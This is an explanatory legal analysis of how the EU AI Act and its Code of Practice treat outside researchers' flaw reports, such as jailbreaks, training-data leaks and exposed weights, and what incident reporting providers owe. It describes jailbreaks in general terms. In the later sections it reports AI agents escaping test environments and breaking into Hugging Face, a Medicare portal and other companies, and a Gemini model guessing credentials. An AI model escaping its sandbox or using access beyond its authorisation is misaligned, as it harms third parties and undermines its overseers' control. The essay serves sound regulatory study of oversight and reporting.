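# Outside researchers' flaw reports under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

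## What is a flaw report, and what does the EU require of the largest AI models?

A flaw report describes a weakness in an AI model to someone who can fix it or warn others. Some come from outside researchers, who test a model without working for the company that made it. The European Union's main law on AI models is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into many products. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. A serious incident must involve harm, but flaw reports often describe weaknesses that have not caused any, and it is much less clear what the EU rules offer the people who write them.

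Suppose a university researcher finds a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The same text gets the chatbots of four companies to give answers they normally refuse to give. As far as she knows, nobody has used it to hurt anyone. She could call it a flaw, a vulnerability, a near miss or an incident, and a company's duties depend a good deal on which term fits.

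### Flaw, vulnerability, near miss, incident

"Flaw" is the broadest of these words. It means a property of a model or its safeguards that could lead to harm, whether or not it has. Her jailbreak is a flaw, but the word has no legal weight. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for meeting the Act's duties. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues define some 35 terms in the glossary, but not "flaw" or "vulnerability".

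In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker reach something they shouldn't, such as a customer database or the file that holds a model's parameters. A jailbreak doesn't fit that definition well. The researcher used an ordinary account and the ordinary chat window and didn't break into anything; the model failed to refuse. Many people still call jailbreaks vulnerabilities, and the Code's list of risk sources includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". But where Samwald and colleagues set out what companies should do, they treat jailbreaking as a test of *safety* mitigations, which govern a model's behaviour. Their *security* mitigations deal with networks, staff access and the theft of parameters, so a rule about security reports does not automatically cover jailbreaks.

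The Code defines a "near miss" as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise." On a broad reading, the jailbreak qualifies, because anyone could have used it to cause a serious incident. A narrower reading requires an actual episode, such as a criminal using the jailbreak to plan an attack on a hospital's network and the hospital's staff stopping them in time.

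The surrounding text supports the narrower reading but does not settle the point. The Code lists reasons for a company to re-examine its safety framework, and it puts near misses in the same item as serious incidents. A separate item covers safeguards that have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective", which describes the researcher's finding much better. The Code also refers to "individual or aggregate data on near misses", and it is more natural to aggregate episodes than properties of a model.

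The last category, a serious incident, requires that a listed kind of harm has resulted, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. No such harm has occurred in her case. If the attack on the hospital had succeeded, the same jailbreak in the same model would have been part of a serious incident.

### Models, systems and the systemic-risk class

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. A chatbot, with its interface, filters and user accounts, is legally an AI system, distinct from the model behind it. The researcher tested four systems, but she may not have found a flaw in all four models, because the safeguard that failed could be in the model's training or in a filter that the company added around it. Samwald and colleagues confine their chapter to providers of models "and not AI systems". But they add that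 an assessment of a model's risks should cover the surrounding software as far as a company can reasonably foresee it, so a broken filter is still relevant to the model's provider.

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that this includes providers based outside the EU, so American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU have the same duties as French ones.

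The heaviest duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. It has explained that the degree of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that power AI agents. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above the threshold, because many companies do not publish their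 training compute. Our researcher may well have three models with systemic risk and one without.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic obligations on documentation and copyright under Article 53, with exceptions for open-source models. Article 55(1) adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out in a one-page chart:

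- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks that the model could create at the level of the whole Union.
- **Serious incidents.** The provider must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
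- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately.

Only the duty on serious incidents requires a provider to tell the regulator about particular events, and it applies only once harm has occurred. A jailbreak that has not yet caused harm is still relevant to the other duties, because it shows that the provider's earlier evaluation overstated the strength of its safeguards. The provider can hardly assess its risks properly while ignoring that. But Article 55 does not specify where providers should get such information, or require them to listen to outsiders.

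What the jailbreak unlocks matters too. Systemic risk, by the Act's definition, is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the Union market. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

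The researcher's trick would be a central concern of the Code if it got four chatbots to explain how to make a nerve agent, but these rules would barely cover it if it only got them to write obscene limericks.

The AI Office supervises compliance with these requirements. Under Article 3(47) of the Act, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. National authorities may receive incident reports about a general-purpose model where appropriate, but only the Commission supervises its provider's compliance.

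### The Code and its signatories

Article 55 is short, so a company may not know what "adequate" protection or a proper risk assessment looks like in practice. The Code is meant to explain this. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission appointed the chairs who led the work. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

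Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but does not settle the question. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the Code an "adequate voluntary tool" and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. But the chapter's own Objectives state that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with these obligations". A year later, a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, likewise noted that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". In EU product law, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard has such a presumption, and an authority that doubts its compliance has to rebut it. A signatory of the Code has a good argument and a sympathetic regulator, which helps a lot in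 practice but is weaker in law than a presumption.

The Commission fines providers for breaching the Act, so it cannot fine a signatory just for departing from the Code. But the signatory would have to show that it met Article 55 in another way.

Most of the leading Western developers have signed. The Commission's list, as it stood in September 2026, had 21 companies for the Code as a whole, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter alone, and must show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright. (The list somewhat overstates the reach of the safety chapter. Companies without a model in the systemic-risk class, and with no plans for one, may choose whether to sign it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and the list does not show which of the smaller firms did.)

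Meta declined to sign the EU code of practice, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It was still absent from the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A provider that doesn't sign still owes the same four duties under Article 55 if its model is in the systemic-risk class. It must "demonstrate compliance through other means", in the words of the Commission's FAQ, and it doesn't get the legal certainty that comes with signing. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

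The difference is larger for outside researchers, because Article 55 gives them no role and any promise to them has to come from the Code or from a company's own policies. Suppose the four chatbots in which the researcher found the flaw belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta and a start-up whose model falls below the compute threshold. OpenAI and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, so they have taken on whatever it says about outside researchers. Meta did not sign it, but must still manage the risk she found. The start-up has neither obligation under these rules unless the Commission designates its model or the company chose to sign the chapter.

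### Dates, powers and fines

The rules came into effect in stages, which Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lays out.

| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them, with requests for information, access to models, recalls and fines |
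| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models released before August 2025 into compliance |

So for the first year, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The transition for older models affects flaw reports. If one of the four chatbots still runs on a model from the spring of 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties that already apply to newer models.

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €3 billion. A provider risks a fine if it breaches its duties intentionally or negligently, ignores a request for information, refuses access to its model or fails to carry out measures the Commission has requested.

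The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, sets out the enforcement procedure. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to its parameters, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, even beyond what the provider gives its own employees. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases that risk serious damage to health or another public interest, it can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, before opening formal proceedings.

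The Commission can use these powers before any harm has occurred. If it learned of the researcher's jailbreak, its staff could reproduce it on the provider's infrastructure and ask why the provider had not dealt with it. Because the Commission has the legal means to act on a flaw, it is more important to know how it would learn of one.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026, days before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act. The main change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The amendments did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) states explicitly. None of the amending regulation's 43 amendments to the Act rewrites Articles 51 to 55 or the fines in Article 101.

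The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. This removes one way the Code could have gained more legal force. The European Union also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that run on a model from the same company or corporate group. Where OpenAI or Google builds both the model and the chatbot, a single authority now oversees both, so it matters less which one contains the flaw. National authorities generally still supervise a chatbot that another company builds on the same model.

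The amendment closest to the researcher's situation is to Article 5, in a different part of the Act. From 2 December 2026, it will ban AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". An accompanying recital calls for corrective measures after "observed or reported circumvention" of safeguards, and a report of circumvention is effectively a report of a jailbreak. The provision does not specify who may send such a report or where, and it applies to systems rather than models. Still, a provider's response to a reported jailbreak will help determine whether its product is legal for this kind of content, whereas Article 55 has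 no equivalent for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a nerve agent.

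## When does a flaw count as a serious incident?

Article 55 obliges providers to report serious incidents, so the meaning of that term decides whether anyone has to tell the AI Office about the researcher's jailbreak. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that ..." at least one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
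- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list is closed, with no "such as" and no catch-all. It leaves out some events that many people in AI safety would call serious, such as the theft of a model's parameters (its "weights") or an agent's escape from its developer's control. These events count only if they lead to one of the four harms.

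### What the definition asks for

The words "leads to" in Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident exclude most flaw reports. EU legislators have explicitly covered harm that has not happened yet in other definitions. Article 3(61) of the same Act defines a "widespread infringement" to include conduct that is "likely to harm" people's collective interests. The NIS 2 Directive, a general EU law on cybersecurity, counts an incident as significant if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption. Article 3(49) has no such wording, so it is hard to argue that it covers a flaw nobody has exploited, however dangerous the flaw is.

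The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning". The nearest official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which was open for consultation from September to 7 November 2025. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The draft expressly excludes reports about models with systemic risk under Article 55, so it applies here only by analogy, although both duties use the same definition of "serious incident".

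Under the draft, a system malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. This includes failures under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A jailbreak fits this definition quite well, because the provider intended the model to refuse, the model complied, and any provider can foresee that people will try to jailbreak it. A researcher who finds one has therefore probably found a malfunction, but not one that has led to any harm.

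The draft's test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. If a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it and the patient suffers, the system has indirectly caused the harm, even though the doctor made the final decision. All the draft's examples of indirect harm involve people who used a system in good faith. It is less clear whether a chatbot indirectly causes harm when a criminal uses it to plan an attack. The draft includes foreseeable misuse, which suggests that it does. But the draft also excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use", and providers would no doubt rely on that exclusion.

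### A definition for systems, a duty for models

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a *model* to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But the definition of a serious incident refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*, which a different company may have built around the model.

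Suppose a Danish start-up builds a medication chatbot for pharmacies on one of OpenAI's models. The start-up loads an out-of-date dosage table, the chatbot passes on a wrong dose, and a patient dies. This is a serious incident because an AI system malfunctioned and someone died, even though the model did what it should have done with the table. It is unclear whether OpenAI has to report it, because Article 55(1)(c) does not say that the model must be at fault, or even how it must be connected to the incident. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, helps a little by describing the case in which the development or use of a model causes a serious incident, but "use" could include the pharmacy's chatbot. A recital can guide the reading of an article but can't add a rule to it.

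In Measure 9.3 of the Code's chapter, Samwald and colleagues deal with the mismatch by asking whether the "involvement" of a signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. Involvement is broader than malfunction and would probably cover the pharmacy case. The gap between model and system therefore matters less for signatories than it does in the Act itself.

### The Code's deadlines

The Act only requires providers to report "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 sets deadlines in days for the initial report, depending on what the model's involvement led to.

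| Outcome | Does Article 3(49) list it? | Initial report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

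The periods of 2, 10 and 15 days match those for high-risk systems in Article 73. The five-day period has no counterpart there.

In every row, the reporting period starts when the provider becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". If a warehouse burns down in March and the provider learns in June that its model helped to plan the arson, the 15 days run from June. This is reasonable, since the provider may have read about the fire without knowing that its model was involved. It also means that a provider that rarely investigates its model's role in incidents will have few deadlines to meet. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but does not explain what those are.

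A provider must report if it can "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the outcome, even without proof. The harm itself must already have occurred, however. Under this measure, a provider must report if it suspects that someone has used the researcher's jailbreak in a known attack, but not if it only fears that someone will eventually misuse it.

The wording doesn't make clear whether suspicion is enough to start the reporting deadline, because a provider that only suspects its model's involvement may not count as "aware" of it. The better reading is that reasonable suspicion is enough, since the rule on suspicion would have no deadline if the provider had to be certain first. After the initial report, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

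### Can the Code widen the duty?

The five-day row stands out because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention. One reading is that Measure 9.3 only sets a shorter deadline for events that already count as serious incidents. Under this reading, if attackers used a model to help them break into a clinic and published its patient records, the model's provider would have five days to report it instead of fifteen. The glossary supports this reading. Where the chapter uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, such as "serious incident", the Act's definition "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation.

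On a broader reading, signatories have promised to report serious breaches whether or not any of the four harms follows. Under Measure 9.3, a breach triggers a report by itself, just as a death does. The theft of a model's weights will seldom lead to a death or a wrecked power station within the first five days, so on the narrow reading the Code's own example would hardly ever apply. Samwald and colleagues also ask for a "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation". The broader reading makes better sense of the measure, but the glossary would support a company that wanted to resist it.

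On either reading, the Code cannot change the Act. A company may promise more than the law requires, and the AI Office can consider a broken promise when deciding how far to trust the company's claim to follow the Code. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has made no such promise and can insist that only the four harms in Article 3(49) count as serious incidents.

The Commission may not accept that argument. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), the Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though this guidance is not binding. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but also say that the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation. So a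 provider that reads the list strictly may well be right, but may have to go to court to establish it.

### Four findings

The researcher's jailbreak, with no known misuse, is not a serious incident, even if it yields instructions for a nerve agent. Measure 9.3 does not change this, since nobody has died, lost property or suffered a breach. But whether misuse is known depends on who has looked for it. If OpenAI searched its logs after receiving her report and found that an attacker had used the same text in the spring, it might discover a serious incident that was already several months old, and its deadline would start from that discovery.

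Now suppose a criminal has used the jailbreak to attack a hospital's network. Whether this is a serious incident, and how soon the provider must report it, depends on what happened at the hospital. If a patient died because the intensive-care monitors failed, the provider has ten days. If the attack destroyed patient records that nobody can restore, the disruption would be irreversible under the draft guidance, and the provider would have two days. If the staff restored everything from backups over a weekend, the disruption was not irreversible. But a few postponed operations could still make it a serious incident if they lengthened patients' hospital stays, because the draft treats a longer stay as serious harm to health. Otherwise, the case would fall into the Code's five-day category for signatories, on the broad reading.

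The provider could still dispute the causal link. An experienced attacker might have managed without the chatbot, in which case the harm would have happened anyway. With a novice, that defence is much weaker. It also matters which of the four chatbots he used:

- If it was OpenAI's or xAI's, the Code's deadlines apply.
- If it was Meta's, only the Act's "without undue delay" does.
- If it was the start-up's, Article 55 requires no report at all, even if patients died, because the start-up's model is outside the systemic-risk class.

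The other three providers have learned that a jailbreak which also works on their models has hurt someone, but they have no serious incident of their own to report.

A model that reveals personal data from its training set is harder to classify. Suppose the researcher finds a prompt that makes a model output strangers' names, addresses and medical details. Nobody has lost money or fallen ill, but the third harm on the list is the infringement of an obligation, and EU data protection law exists to protect a fundamental right. If showing her those records infringes that law, the harm occurred when they appeared on her screen. This is the only kind of finding where an outside researcher could encounter a serious incident just by testing.

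Article 3(49) does not say that such an infringement must be serious, so read literally, revealing a single stranger's address might count. The draft guidance would include only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Its examples concern discrimination in recruitment and credit scoring, and misidentification by biometric systems, not leaked data. Under the draft, revealing one address is not reportable, but a prompt that reliably produces thousands of people's medical details probably is, within 15 days. The provider also has to judge whether the output infringed the law at all, which lawyers could dispute for years. The Code's test of reasonable suspicion helps only with causation.

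The last finding is a misconfigured cloud folder from which anyone can download model weights that the company has not published. This is almost certainly not a serious incident under Article 3(49). None of the four harms has occurred, and it is doubtful whether an error in a company's file storage is a malfunctioning "of an AI system".

The Code comes closer to covering it. Its glossary counts an event as exfiltration if an unauthorised actor, or the model itself, gains access to the weights, even without copying them. So if the logs show that a stranger opened the folder, a signatory should report within five days, at least on the broad reading of Measure 9.3. If nobody did, the weights were exposed but not exfiltrated, and the case for a report is weak. But the researcher may have to open one of the files to check that they are real, and she could then become the unauthorised actor whose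 access makes the event reportable.

### The Hugging Face breach

All four of those findings are hypothetical, but a real case tested the definition in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model.

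OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public. Anthropic's models had broken into three companies during similar tests. OpenAI's report does not show that it was obliged to send one. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company loses little by reporting when it may not have to.

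Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful. They write that the definition of a serious incident "arguably" does not cover the breach, because it led to no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. (They cite Bastians and Herbosch for this, although those two reach the opposite conclusion about this breach.) Bas Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, also presents the duty as uncertain in the title of *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026).

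The list of harms explains why they hesitate. Nobody was hurt. Critical infrastructure must be "necessary for the provision of an essential service", a description that would be hard to apply to a site for sharing AI models, and the disruption must also be irreversible. Serious harm to property is possible in principle, but the draft guidance limits this to property that its owner can no longer use for its purpose, and a server that engineers can clean and restart does not fit. The remaining category is fundamental rights. If the agents reached personal data that Hugging Face held, the intrusion might have led to an infringement of data protection law, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

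On the available evidence, OpenAI probably owed a report under the Code, but it is uncertain whether the Act alone would have required one. OpenAI signed the Code, and Measure 9.3 lists "cyberattacks" among the serious cybersecurity breaches. The company knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so its initial report was due by 26 July. Informing officials privately may not have been enough, since the measure requires a report with specified contents.

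### Tests, unreleased models and places outside the EU

The breach also raised the question of whether these rules apply while a company is still testing a model. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports their criticism and the reply from Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

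The Commission's guidelines support Regnier. They treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through development and release, and they apply the duties to assess and reduce risks throughout. A provider may even have to notify the Commission of a model before training ends. Recital 115 mentions a model's development as well as its use. But the guidelines are not binding, and the exclusion is in the Act itself. The exclusion seems strongest for a model that a company tests but never releases, because the company never becomes that model's provider under the Act. OpenAI could not have relied on the exclusion completely, because it had released one of its two models.

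Geography could matter too. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) identifies Hugging Face as an American company. Article 3(49) does not explicitly require the harm to occur in the EU, although an infringement of Union law needs some connection with the EU. Regnier's condition about the internal market is narrower. One of OpenAI's agents also breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month before telling the Australian government. It is doubtful that the Commission would treat this breach as reportable unless it had effects in Europe, even though the loss of control was much the same.

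Several later incidents would be harder to fit within the definition than the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the case and legal experts' doubts about how far the regulators' powers extend. If the model only looked around, it caused none of the four harms, and Google could say that the breach was not "serious" even in the Code's sense. Because an outside laboratory ran the test, it would also matter when Google learned of its model's involvement.

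Agents from different companies could also make it hard to establish who caused an incident. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft Article 73 guidance for assuming that each incident has one system and one cause. If several agents attack the same server and any one of them would have succeeded alone, removing any single agent would not have prevented the harm, so a strict version of the draft's causal test would find that none of them caused it. This problem does not arise in the Hugging Face case, because every agent ran on an OpenAI model and only the involvement of the provider's models matters under the Code. It would have arisen if the agents had belonged to three companies, because each company could have blamed the other two.

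The Commission has not settled any of this. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fischer and Presta add that the AI Office had found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. In late November the Commission was still gathering facts. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that it had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response.

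Hugging Face was an outsider too, but it could report a breach because it had suffered one. It disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI publicly connected the attack with OpenAI's own agents. If a researcher had warned OpenAI in June that agents could get out of that test environment, she would have described the same weakness before it hurt anyone. Neither Article 55 nor Measure 9.3 would have required OpenAI to send her warning to the AI Office as a serious incident.

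## What must a company do with an outsider's report?

A company that need not pass a warning on to the AI Office may still have to act on it. Article 55 does not mention outsiders, so for signatories the answer depends on the Code. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, has no single procedure for outsiders' reports, but a report can fall under several of its measures on incidents, monitoring and security. Some of these measures bind signatories much more firmly than others.

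The words "Signatories will" introduce a promise. A list after "such as" or "e.g." only gives examples of how to keep that promise, so a signatory can choose another way. A list after "including" is stricter, because the glossary treats the listed items as "the minimum required".

### Information about serious incidents

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to check outside sources for serious incidents, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases (public collections of cases in which AI has done harm). A researcher can therefore reach a company just by publishing. The measure introduces these sources with "such as", so a company could skip one without breaking its promise, but it would struggle to defend a review that left out published research altogether.

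Signatories must also "facilitate the reporting" of information by users, downstream companies and "other third parties". Outside researchers are third parties, and this sounds like a duty to open an inbox for them. But the measure also specifies how signatories should do it, which is by telling these people about direct reporting channels, "if available". A company that has no channel has nothing to tell them. The channel may also lead to the authorities instead of the company, so a link to an official form could be enough. (The AI Office's tools, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes them, include one for insiders and one for downstream providers.)

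The caveat "if available" comes after both destinations and seems to apply to both. It could be read more strictly as applying only to the authorities' channels, which would make more sense because a signatory doesn't control those but can open its own inbox whenever it likes.

Both duties cover only "relevant information about serious incidents". The researcher's jailbreak has not harmed anyone, so Measure 9.1 does not require a company to look for her paper or tell her where to send a report.

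One of the Code's recitals says that information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the harm, so companies need to keep track of it beforehand. Her email would be such information if someone used the jailbreak a month later. Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep, for at least five years, documentation of what they gather under the commitment on incidents. It is doubtful whether that covers an email about an unexploited flaw, but a cautious company would keep the email.

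Little is public about how companies handle this. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for serious incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information about such frameworks at any of the five. Companies may still have internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had protocols for AI safety incidents.

### Monitoring a model after release

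Measure 3.5 fits the researcher's finding much better. It requires signatories to carry out post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a released model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" to judge whether its systemic risks are still acceptable. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a nerve agent is plainly relevant to that judgment, whether or not anyone has used it.

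The measure lists eleven examples of monitoring methods, and most of them involve people outside the company. They include:

- anonymous reporting channels
- incident reporting forms
- bug bounties, which pay people for finding and reporting flaws
- evaluations run by a community of users or researchers
- support for scientific study of the model with independent researchers

Signatories must "take into account" these example methods, but they may decide against every one that involves outsiders. A company could rely solely on the listed methods that need no outside help, such as analysing logs of the model's inputs and outputs or monitoring its hidden reasoning.

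It would need a good reason, however, because monitoring must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether through best practice or something more advanced. Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A signatory without a bounty for jailbreaks would therefore find it harder to call its monitoring appropriate if most leading developers ran one, but the definition would put little pressure on it if none did.

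The AI Office can also ask for an explanation. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their "key decisions" on risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. Its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, covered the monitoring of released models as well as security and external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). (Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first to 24 August.)

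CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories on 17 July 2026 that analysing how people use a model can support monitoring. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that usage data should supplement pre-release tests and feed into several stages of the risk assessment. Usage data is valuable, but it is a poor substitute for outsiders' reports. A jailbreak that only one researcher knows would appear in the logs as a handful of odd conversations among millions, and the company's filters might not flag them because the jailbreak works by getting past safeguards.

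Measure 3.5 contains one firm duty towards outsiders. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators, who neither depend on the provider nor are under its control, free access to the model. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written-out reasoning where it exists. The signatory must publish its criteria for choosing them. It need not provide this access if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's conditions. The signatory also promises, subject to conditions, not to retaliate against the evaluators.

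The company may use evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train its models on their test inputs or outputs without express permission. This could complicate fixing a jailbreak, since one way to do that is to train the model to refuse it, and training on an evaluator's prompts would require that permission. The Code places no such restriction on prompts emailed by someone outside the programme.

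Under Measure 7.4, a company's Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the company considers the model's risks acceptable, must include any available reports from evaluators who tested the model before release. Confidentiality can limit this, but the AI Office will often see what those evaluators wrote. The Code does not require the company to include a report from an uninvited researcher.

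### Why the security channels leave out most jailbreaks

The Code's strongest provision on reporting channels is in Appendix 4.5, on security. Signatories should set up "secure communication channels for third parties to report security issues" and, as appropriate, run bug bounties for "public-facing endpoints", the addresses where a company's servers accept requests from outside.

A signatory cannot dismiss these measures as easily as the examples in Measure 3.5. If it departs from one, Measure 6.2 requires it to achieve the same objective another way, and it must justify the alternative in its Model Report. The objective here is to make security issues easier to report. Instead of running a secure inbox, a company could perhaps contract with a platform that handles such reports, but it could not decide that it didn't need outsiders' reports.

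These channels serve Commitment 6, which aims to limit the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The secure inbox is meant for reports of problems like unpublished model weights left in an open cloud folder. A jailbreak usually doesn't qualify, because the researcher who found it hasn't broken into anything. Her text passes through a public-facing endpoint, but the Code's bounties are meant to check "network software integrity", and the network software worked properly.

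Commitment 6 covers some jailbreaks. For example, a prompt that made an AI agent copy its own weights to a stranger's server, or reveal the passwords that protect them, would lead to theft or unauthorised access. The commitment would not cover a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text, even instructions for making a nerve agent.

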